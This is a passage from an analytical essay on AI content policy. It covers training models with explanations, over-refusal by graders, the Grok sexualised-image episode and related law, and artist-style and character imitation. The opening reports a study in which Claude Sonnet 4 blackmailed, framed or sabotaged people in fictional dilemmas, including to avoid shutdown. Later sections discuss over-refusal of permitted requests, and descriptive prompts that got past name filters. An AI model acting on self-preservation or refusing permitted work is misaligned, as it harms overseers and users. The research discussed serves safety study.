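A model that learns only from examples may learn the wrong lesson. If every example shows the model declining to write "I will hurt you", it could learn to avoid those words, or it could learn not to frighten people. Only the second lesson covers an implied threat like the note about the dog. Explaining the reason for declining might steer the model towards that lesson.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of this idea on a different problem, stopping Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. Three such dilemmas gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. On average, it did the wrong thing 22% of the time.

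The researchers first generated many dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. Despite this similarity, the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

Next, Kutasov and colleagues generated transcripts with added prompt instructions that had the assistant explain its ethics and values as it acted. They removed the instructions before training, as OpenAI does with its policy text. The best version of the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of training text lowered it to about 1%. The assistant had also behaved well in the earlier transcripts, so the explanations probably caused most of the improvement. Results were similar when every dataset was cut to the same 8,000 transcripts.

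The most efficient training data put the user, rather than the assistant, in the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the assistant's own dilemmas, and gave better results on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour. The results depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer as a last step to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate went back up to 19%.

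Training on documents helped too. Kutasov and colleagues had models write texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

There is a good case for including reasons in training on implied content, because a reason extends to cases that nobody wrote down. A developer can't list every way to threaten a neighbour, just as Anthropic can't list every dilemma. But none of the three tests measured what a model's text implied, and a model that has learned not to commit plain acts such as blackmail and sabotage may still write a menacing note for a user. The closest equivalent test would be to train one model on refusals of open threats and another on the same refusals with reasons, then count the veiled threats each one writes.

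Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas that resembled the test lowered the test score but did not improve the model on separate automated audits. They consider this risky because it hides a problem without removing much of it. A developer who uses the same detector to train a model and then to check it runs the same risk, because hints that the detector can't recognise would go unnoticed both times.

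### The cost to harmless requests

A grader that judges meaning can easily become too strict. In the earlier example, a novelist wants a closed-door scene, which OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed. If the grader gives every hint of sex a safety score of 0.2, the scene's overall score is 0.18, while a polite offer to write about the couple's breakfast instead might score 0.5. The model would learn to turn the novelist away, which is over-refusal even though the reply is friendly and never explicitly refuses.

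Safe-completion training offers some protection against refusals of harmless requests, because an unhelpful answer receives little reward. But a well-explained refusal can also get a high helpfulness score, so the model can still be rewarded for declining a harmless request if the grader accepts its explanation.

The published results are encouraging but limited. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, safe-completion training slightly improved helpfulness on benign prompts. Helpfulness rose by about half a point out of four, with no loss of safety, across their whole biology set, which included harmless questions that looked dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless, judgmental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. These are a company's results for its own models. Other systems can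 do far worse, as gpt-oss-safeguard did when it screened conversations in the TrajSafe experiments.

None of these figures separately measures how models handle requests for permitted implication, such as closed-door scenes. A company's average could improve even as its model became more restrictive about romantic fiction, because such stories are a small share of what people ask for.

Unbalanced training data can teach a grader to judge a remark by its topic instead of what it conveys. Suppose a developer collects 100 remarks about somebody's family, of which 90 are veiled threats and 10 are sincere compliments. A grader that flagged every mention of a family would be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about threats. If each threat were paired with a matching compliment, the same shortcut would be right only half the time. To do better, the grader would have to use whatever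 distinguishes the two, such as who is speaking and what they want.

The two examples in a pair should be as alike as possible, as in tests of detectors. For example, "You have a lovely family" is kind when a new neighbour says it and menacing when a bank robber does. A grader given only the sentence can't judge both cases correctly, so the data has to include the setting.

The model's own training must also include the pairs, because a good grader doesn't help if it never scores the permitted cases. Suppose the novelist's scene and the threatening note about the dog each have a helpfulness of 0.9, and a harmless substitute earns 0.5 in both cases. The model learns to write both if the grader gives each hint 1.0, and neither if it gives each 0.2. It learns to write the scene and decline the note only if the grader scores them differently.

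## Observed in use: Grok's sexualised images and the law on intimate images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to a post by the person pictured. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, users asked for pictures of public figures and private individuals in bikinis or lingerie, some in provocative poses. Many of the pictures contained no nudity, so a detector that looks for exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals would not have flagged them.

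xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", as well as sexualising children. Few people would call an ordinary bikini pornographic, so it was unclear whether the policy covered the commonest of these pictures.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed its approach under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. On 14 January 2026 the company announced measures to stop Grok editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). AFP reported that X would also block users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where this was illegal.

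Grok was no longer supposed to put real women in bikinis, but Musk described a looser standard for invented people. With adult content switched on, he said, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films, though this would vary with each country's laws.

### What AI Forensics counted

The most detailed early study was *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics. It analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account on X and 20,000 images that the account had generated, all from 25 December to 1 January. The collection was not filtered by content. About 8,500 users had requested the images.

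Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether they were in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. It detected people in 94% of the images. Of the images with people, 55% showed minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. The headline figure is that 53% of all the images showed people in minimal attire, slightly higher than the result of combining these percentages (55% of 94% is about 52%).

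Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A check of that size would expose a badly wrong classifier, but not one that was off by a few percentage points. Age is also harder to judge from a picture than clothing is. Gemini put the apparent age at 18 or under in 2% of images. That category includes some adults, so the figure isn't a count of illegal images of minors.

The study couldn't show how many of the people had consented, but it offers some indirect evidence. Of the posts mentioning Grok, 95% were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, and only about a quarter of the posts were requests for images. Gemini recognised public figures in 6% of the images, and Bouchaud infers from this that most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Some may have shown invented people,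 whom Gemini wouldn't have recognised either.

"Minimal attire" is also a broad category. It includes a woman who was already wearing a bikini in the original photo, and excludes a fully dressed woman whom Grok had put in a degrading pose. The sample covers one holiday week of public posts on X, so it can't show how often people made such images privately or at other times of year. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the findings apply beyond this sample.

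Other researchers used different categories. The New York Times (2026) had one AI model find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another judge whether the images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. It also reported a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. From this, the Center estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images in eleven days. The Center didn't say how many were made without consent, as AFP noted. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour over one day.

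The number of images was very large in each of these results. They don't show that Grok's output became more sexual between the AI Forensics sample and the Center's slightly later one, because "sexualised" and "minimal attire" mean different things.

### After the restrictions

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Limiting the tool to subscribers would reduce the number of images, but not necessarily the share showing minimal attire. The fall therefore suggests that X had also changed what Grok would generate.

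After the change on X, Grok's own website and app could still produce much more explicit images. Euronews reported that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

Reuters also found that Grok would still generate sexualised images of people when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An image generator usually can't determine whether someone has agreed to an edit, but here the users had stated that there was no consent, so the difficulty of establishing it doesn't explain the failure.

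### Where a bikini picture falls in UK law

Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which the Online Safety Act 2023 added, defines when a picture shows someone "in an intimate state". The definition covers sexual acts, anything else that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and certain acts involving the toilet. It also covers "all or part of the person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts".

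"Exposed" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes body parts visible through "wet or otherwise transparent clothing" and parts "covered only with underwear". It also includes parts hidden by something other than clothing, such as a hand, an object or digital blurring, if the hidden area is no larger than underwear would typically cover.

This last provision applies to some implied nudity. If a naked woman covers her breasts with her hands, the picture still counts as intimate although none of the listed parts is in view. A picture with small black bars over the same parts also counts. But a sheet drawn up to her collarbones hides far more than underwear would, so that picture probably falls outside the definition unless she is doing something sexual, even if every viewer is certain that she is naked.

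A bikini leaves part of the breasts and buttocks bare, so a bikini picture could fall within the basic definition. But an exception usually excludes it, because a picture isn't intimate if it shows something "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", other than breastfeeding. The UK definition therefore depends partly on social convention, since people ordinarily see bikinis on beaches but not strangers in underwear, even when the two garments cover the same skin.

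Some bikini pictures could still be intimate, because a transparent bikini or a plainly sexual pose is not ordinarily seen in public. A bikini in an office is harder to classify, because section 66D doesn't specify whether the setting matters. But an edit that puts a fully clothed woman into an ordinary, opaque bikini on a beach probably doesn't create an intimate image under UK law, even if she never agreed to it.

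The same definition applies to several offences. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an artificial one, was already illegal when the Grok episode began. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one, but these offences came into force only on 6 February 2026, after the worst of the episode. A person who asks for such an image commits an offence even if nobody makes it, for example because the tool refuses.

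Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a tool for generating these images. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool being used without the consent of the person shown. All these laws rely on section 66D, so an ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside them too.

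This creates a problem for the block that X announced in January, which named bikinis but applied only where creating the images was illegal. Read literally, the block would have let UK users create many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry. Only X's separate restriction on editing photographs of real people clearly covered them.

### The American and European definitions

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers a narrower range of image content. It criminalises knowingly publishing certain intimate images of identifiable people, including "digital forgeries", which are made with AI or other software and which a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from authentic images.

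The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from an earlier law, the US Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That definition covers "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", certain images of sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. It doesn't mention underwear, and bare buttocks alone don't count.

The table shows how the two definitions would probably apply to realistic pictures of an identifiable woman who hasn't consented and isn't doing anything sexual.

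| What the picture shows | Intimate in the UK? | Intimate in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Full frontal nudity | Yes | Yes |
| A naked woman whose hands cover her breasts and genitals | Yes | Probably not |
| A naked woman under a sheet up to her collarbones | Probably not | No |
| A woman wearing only opaque underwear | Yes | No |
| A woman whose breasts are visible through wet clothing | Yes | Arguable, since they are not "uncovered" |
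| A woman in an ordinary bikini at the beach | Probably not | No |

For a forged image of an adult that meets the US definition, prosecutors must also show that the person didn't consent to its publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm. Harm to reputation or mental health counts, but only if the image meets the definition, so a woman's distress at a bikini picture doesn't bring the picture within the Act.

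The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This gives them a reason to remove doubtful images, perhaps including some that the definition leaves out.

The European Union has instead chosen to ban the systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material, both applying from 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The member states, acting through the Council, and the European Parliament proposed similar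 bans in March 2026.

The ban on intimate images covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A provider is liable only if such material is the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A general-purpose generator can therefore fall within the ban even if its developer never marketed it as an undressing tool. The developer would struggle to argue that such images were unforeseeable after thousands of users had obtained the same kind in a week.

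The EU ban covers only intimate material, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as depictions of a person's intimate parts or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. An ordinary bikini picture probably meets neither description. The EU rule is stricter than the American one about consent and applies to the company that supplies the tool, but both rules seem to exclude Grok's mildest edits.

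### The investigations

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act covers much less of what happens inside a chatbot. Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. Pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Ofcom can therefore have power over a picture that Grok posts on X but not over the same picture made privately in the app.

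On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, and the company had fixed this. It made no finding on the duties it set aside. It had not issued a provisional decision against X on the remaining duties, but planned another update before the end of the year. A decision against X might not cover ordinary bikini pictures, because the case now concerns only illegal content.

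The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, announced investigations of X and xAI on 3 February (ICO, 2026). They cover how the companies processed personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images. A photograph of an identifiable woman can be personal data whatever she is wearing, so the investigations could reach edits that fall outside section 66D. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls this arguably the more straightforward route for regulators. The ICO doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

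On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X did this properly before deploying Grok's functions in the EU. A Commission official told reporters at the time that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission. It does not seem to have issued a decision yet.

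Macfarlanes also mentions an investigation by the California Department of Justice. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter in January demanding that it stop producing non-consensual intimate images. The case doesn't appear to have led to a public court judgment on which images are unlawful.

### Why consent matters more than exposure

Suppose Priya posts a photograph of herself giving a talk in a suit. A stranger has a chatbot edit it to show her in a bikini and posts the result underneath, where her colleagues will see it. A month later, Priya posts a holiday photograph of herself in the same bikini. A program that measured bare skin would give the two bikini pictures the same score, even though Priya chose to publish only the holiday photograph and the stranger undressed her in the other.

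It also matters whether the person pictured is real. If the stranger had asked for an invented woman in that bikini, the picture would have humiliated nobody. Even a topless picture of an imaginary adult may do less harm than a bikini picture of Priya. Musk's standard also treats the picture of Priya as worse, whereas a rule on form based only on exposure would treat the topless picture as worse.

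The laws on intimate images already reflect this to some extent. They depend on who is in the picture and whether she consented, but most apply only to pictures that meet a threshold of exposure or sexual conduct. A law can therefore have a strong consent requirement and still not cover a bikini edit.

A new UK offence drops the requirement of exposure, so it can apply even when the person pictured is fully clothed. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans sharing a picture of someone with real or apparent semen on it without their consent, though the ban was not yet in force when the government published the provision. Parliament evidently accepted that an image can sexually humiliate someone without exposing their body.

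An AI developer can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented, and a user can lie about it, but the developer can compare an uploaded photograph with the edited result. A rule against making people in uploaded photographs wear less would stop the stranger's edit of the photograph from Priya's talk, while still allowing her to brighten the sky in her holiday picture. Similarly, the UK offence of creating an intimate image doesn't cover an edit that adds nothing intimate to the original. According to Cuatrecasas, an edit doesn't count as manipulation under the EU rule if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

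This comparison is only a proxy for consent. A model that relied on it would refuse Priya's own request to see herself in a new swimsuit, and would miss an edit that left her clothes alone but put her in a sexual pose. The comparison also can't be made when a user types a celebrity's name and uploads nothing. A developer would need a separate rule for recognisable people, and the model would have to recognise them.

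### Swimwear, satire and fashion

Bikinis are ordinary clothes, and there are good reasons not to treat every picture of one as sexual. Swimmers compete in revealing costumes, shops sell swimwear with photographs of people wearing it, and customers may want to try it on digitally. A rule that blocked all such pictures would also imply that what millions of people wear on holiday is shameful.

Consent also has problems as a general test. A rule requiring consent for every altered image of a real person would restrict visual satire of politicians, who rarely agree to be mocked. In Bouchaud's study, roughly a third of the more than 350 public figures whom Grok depicted were political. Some of those pictures may have been propaganda and others jokes, but the rule would forbid both, along with harmless edits such as adding a hat to a photo of a prime minister.

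These objections succeed against a ban on bikini pictures and against a consent requirement for every edit, but they are much weaker against a rule on realistic edits that undress or sexualise an identifiable person without consent. Under that rule, a swimwear shop could still get permission from its models, a customer could agree to a digital fitting, and a satirist could draw a minister in swimming trunks as an obvious cartoon. The rule doesn't match the harm perfectly, but the legitimate uses it would prevent seem few.

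There is also a case for keeping criminal law narrower than a company's rules. People need to know in advance what they could be imprisoned for, and "uncovered" is easier to apply than "humiliating". When a company wrongly refuses an edit, the user usually loses one picture, so the company can reasonably forbid the bikini edit of Priya even where the law doesn't, as long as it lets adults use their own photographs.

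Satire about real politicians remains the hardest exception. A photorealistic picture of a male president in a bikini might comment on his vanity, while a similar picture of a female backbencher might only degrade her. Both are public figures who didn't consent, and the pictures could show the same amount of skin. The US exception for matters of public concern is relevant, but the Act applies it only to pictures that are already intimate. The developer therefore has to decide whether a bikini picture makes a point about the politician or only undresses them.

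## Observed in use: imitation of artists' styles and of characters

In March 2025, nine months before the Grok episode, people began using ChatGPT to make selfies, family photographs and internet memes look like scenes from the films of Studio Ghibli, Hayao Miyazaki's Japanese animation company. The pictures borrowed the films' soft pastel colours. OpenAI had just released a new image generator, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave himself a Ghibli-style profile picture (Fortune, 2025). The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) argued that the ability to work with styles is what makes generative AI so powerful and so controversial.

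### Living artists and studios

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released with the generator, said that ChatGPT would refuse requests to imitate a living artist's style. OpenAI called this a conservative approach for that version, while it learned how artists were using the tool. The company told reporters that it still permitted "broader studio styles".

OpenAI had already described the same refusal for its earlier generator, DALL·E 3, in 2023, as eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* pointed out. The permission for studios may have been new, since Creative Bloq reported that ChatGPT had previously told some users it couldn't imitate Ghibli because the studio's style was protected. Even after the change, The Decoder got Ghibli-style pictures from some requests and copyright warnings from others, as it reported in *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts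 but allows studio styles*. It suspected that the language model was producing the warnings without a rule requiring them.

Futurism's *Getting Animated* objected that Miyazaki pioneered the Ghibli look and is still alive. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should refuse a request for Miyazaki's style, but a user can get much the same picture by asking for Ghibli's. The distinction has some merit, because many people contribute to a studio's films and no single person can claim the result. But a studio can lose customers to imitations just as a person can.

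The rule also seems to depend more on the wording of the request than on the picture. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user described asking ChatGPT for a picture in the style of the living photographer Alex Webb. ChatGPT refused, then suggested describing the look instead of naming him. This is one user's experience, but a refusal of that kind restricts the use of Webb's name more than the imitation of his style.

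### Why the law treats styles and characters differently

Copyright protects a particular painting or film, but not its style. A portrait of a user's dog in the style of Studio Ghibli therefore probably doesn't infringe copyright, as long as it doesn't copy from a particular drawing. A picture of Totoro, the studio's best-known creature, could infringe even if it shows him doing something he never did on screen, because copyright can also protect a distinctive character.

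In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office also said that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style as a separate element of a work, and it declined to recommend a new right in style for the time being. The Office was more sympathetic to artists in its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. It said that pictures in a similar style could harm the market for the works a model was trained on, and that this harm could count against a developer who claims fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

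The boundary between style and expression isn't perfectly sharp. In a case about a sample of Kraftwerk's music, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice warned that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, "especially when combined". The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) reports that the court substantially agreed with him in April 2026.

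That judgment defined pastiche under EU copyright law, which has an exception for it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026), the new work must evoke an existing one while being noticeably different from it, and must use its protected elements in a recognisable creative dialogue. A picture that borrows only a general style uses nothing protected, so it doesn't need the exception.

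The law blog TechnoLlama argues that the definition is broad enough to cover much of what image generators do, such as drawing Superman in the style of the painter Caspar David Friedrich. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, agrees that the definition may cover some AI outputs, but expects the "three-step test" to limit it. Under that test, an exception to copyright must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. A court could therefore allow a fan's mash-up and still rule against a business that sells imitations as substitutes for the original.

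### What the court cases are about

Most of the lawsuits against image generators concern copying, even when resentment about style motivates them. *Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closest to a case about style. A group of artists filed it in January 2023 as the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The claims mainly concern the use of the artists' pictures to build the models.

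The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. They say Midjourney wrongly suggested that they endorsed it by promoting a list of artists whose styles it could imitate, and that it copied the distinctive look of their work. These claims do concern style, but they rely on the law on misleading customers rather than on copyright. The court will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether to certify the class and whether to decide any claims without a trial.

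In *Disney and Universal v. Midjourney*, the studios complained in 2025 that Midjourney could draw characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, and the court has joined the two cases. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that Midjourney defends its training as fair use, and that the studios' lawyer says they don't want to close the company, only to stop it copying their films and programmes. Midjourney has also tried to make the studios reveal how they use AI, arguing that if they train their own models on unlicensed work, this would show that the practice is customary in the industry.

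On 29 September 2026, a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported that the court had not yet ruled on Midjourney's attempt to dismiss a claim that it is responsible for infringement by its users. Midjourney relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

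The British case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, gives little guidance on the images that generators produce. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed copyright in its photographs, and Stability replied that the outputs didn't copy a substantial part of any photograph. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped this claim before the trial ended because Stability had blocked the prompts involved. Getty also dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK.

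The High Court rejected the remaining claim, that the model was itself an infringing copy, on 4 November 2025. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" of Getty's works and are the product of patterns learnt in training. Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. Getty is also suing Stability in California.

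A newer American case could test the line between style and expression more directly. EVOX Productions says that Stable Diffusion's training data included about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that Stability answers the part of the claim about outputs by arguing that EVOX is trying to protect a mere "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

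### Characters that nobody named

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that blocking the names of protected characters was not enough to keep the characters out of generated pictures. They tested five image generators and one video generator on 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. GPT-4V, a vision model, judged whether each character was recognisable in the result, with 82.5% accuracy.

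Playground v2.5, the image generator studied most closely, drew about 60% of the characters recognisably when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt instead described them in about 60 words without the name. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough, as when "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The words that worked best were generally those that appeared most often beside a character's name in the captions of a large collection of training pictures. If a generator's training pictures include few video-game plumbers other than Mario, it has few other examples to draw on.

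DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character, but some descriptions without the name still led it to draw one. Mario, for example, appeared in full. Only the prompts were indirect, so the study shows the weakness of a rule about requests, rather than models hinting at characters they had learned to avoid.

He and colleagues also tested two safeguards on requests that named the character. In prompt rewriting, which DALL·E already used, a language model replaces the user's request with a more generic one. In negative prompting, the generator steers away from listed words, here the character's name and ten words associated with it. The last column gives another model's average estimate of the probability that the picture still showed the general kind of thing requested, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse.

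| Safeguard | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with the general request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompting | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

One rewritten prompt for Mario suggests why rewriting alone falls short. It left out his name but kept his bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls, so a generator that can draw Mario from a description will still draw him.

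The combination also worked well on the other open image generators, but less well on the video generator, where it reduced the number of recognisable characters from 28 to 11. It depends on identifying the character to avoid, and He and colleagues mostly assumed that this had been done. The character is harder to identify when the user types "plumber" instead of "Mario".

These generators are now old, so the percentages are out of date. But in their 2025 tests of concept erasure, Fuchi and Takagi found a similar gap between names and descriptions, especially for artists' styles.

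### Measuring the similarity of styles

Software that recognises Mario only has to decide whether he is there. To compare styles, researchers usually turn each picture into a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained a network to produce such lists, which they compared with a standard formula:

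```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here `a` and `b` are the lists of numbers for two pictures. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's overall size. The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The network had to compare pictures by style, regardless of what they showed. Somepalli and colleagues collected 511,921 pictures whose captions mentioned an artist, a medium or an art movement, and trained the network to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures that shared one of these labels. They also trained it to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture. The alterations included flipping and rotation but not blurring or changes of colour, which would have changed the style.

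They tested the network on about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists. For each test picture, they checked whether the most similar picture in the rest of the collection was by the same artist. The artist matched in 64.6% of cases, compared with 0.09% for random guessing. In an easier test with four options, 30 people with no training in art did worse than the network and nearly all the other software.

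Many of its mistakes are ones a person could understandably make. It confused Monet with Sisley and Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with Braque, his fellow cubist. To see how this can happen, suppose the average list for Monet is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for Sisley is (0.6, 0.8). A new picture with the list (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.99 against both. The high score shows that the picture looks like a Monet, but not that anybody was imitating Monet instead of Sisley.

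Scores are more useful for comparing generators. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the styles of 96 artists and compared each result with the average of the artist's real work. After looking at the pictures, they proposed that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. The fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski scored low, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney imitated him well. The researchers then found a press report that his work had been missing from version 2.1's training data. An artist could use such a score to check whether a company had removed a style.

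The network was much less reliable on generated pictures. When the prompt asked simply for a painting in an artist's style, the closest picture in the training collection had that artist's name in its caption only 24.5% of the time. With prompts written by real users, which often named several artists, the figure was 5.7%. These figures don't show whether the network failed to recognise the styles or the generator failed to imitate them.

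Later measures such as *DiffSim* (2024), which compares pictures using the internal features of a diffusion model, still measure only resemblance. A score doesn't prove that a generator trained on an artist's work, since it may have learned the style from the artist's followers, and it doesn't show that a picture copies anything that copyright protects. Researchers would have to ask viewers whether the picture makes them think of the artist. The score is an even weaker guide to whether a buyer would accept the imitation instead of the real thing.

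### Is imitation a harm?

Suppose an illustrator called Ines has spent fifteen years developing a way of painting foxes in ink and gold leaf, and earns her living from book covers. A publisher who would once have hired her types her name into an image generator and gets a fox that any of her readers would take for hers. The picture doesn't copy any of her paintings, but she has lost a commission. The generator could imitate her only because it was trained on her pictures, which for many artists is what distinguishes it from an ordinary competitor.

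Some lawyers think courts may take such losses seriously. An expert quoted in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* called the fair-use question "very much open". He said the effect on an artist's market could be much greater if a company optimised and marketed its model for imitating that artist.

Defenders of imitation reply that art has always developed this way. Monet and Sisley painted so similarly that software confuses their work, and cubism would have been poorer if Picasso could have stopped Braque from using it. A young illustrator who studies Ines's foxes learns from her without paying. Many imitations also don't replace a sale. A family that turned a holiday photograph into a Ghibli scene would not have hired the studio instead, and OpenAI described such pictures as "delightful and inspired original fan creations".

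This is a strong argument against letting anyone own a style, but a weaker defence of everything a generator does with one. A human imitator needs years of practice, can finish only so many covers, and usually develops habits of their own, while a generator can produce covers for many publishers at once. A defender can answer that photography also put portrait painters out of work, and few people now think it should have been banned. That may justify the technology, but it doesn't settle whether the company should pay the people whose pictures it used.

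Imitating a studio's style raises concerns besides money. During the Ghibli craze, the White House posted a Ghibli-style cartoon of a woman from the Dominican Republic crying during her arrest. Studio Ghibli lost no sales, but the post linked a look that viewers associate with its gentle films to a deportation campaign. Miyazaki, who had criticized early uses of AI in animation in 2016, might reasonably have minded that more than the selfies.

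### Three possible bans

A ban on names would be easy to apply. It would stop the publisher from typing "Ines" and make it harder for a company to advertise with her name. The use of artists' names in advertising is part of the complaint in the Andersen case. But the publisher could still ask for foxes in ink and gold leaf, and the ban would also block a student who wanted to see how Ines might have drawn a hare. If users could still name studios, the ban would not prevent images like the White House cartoon.

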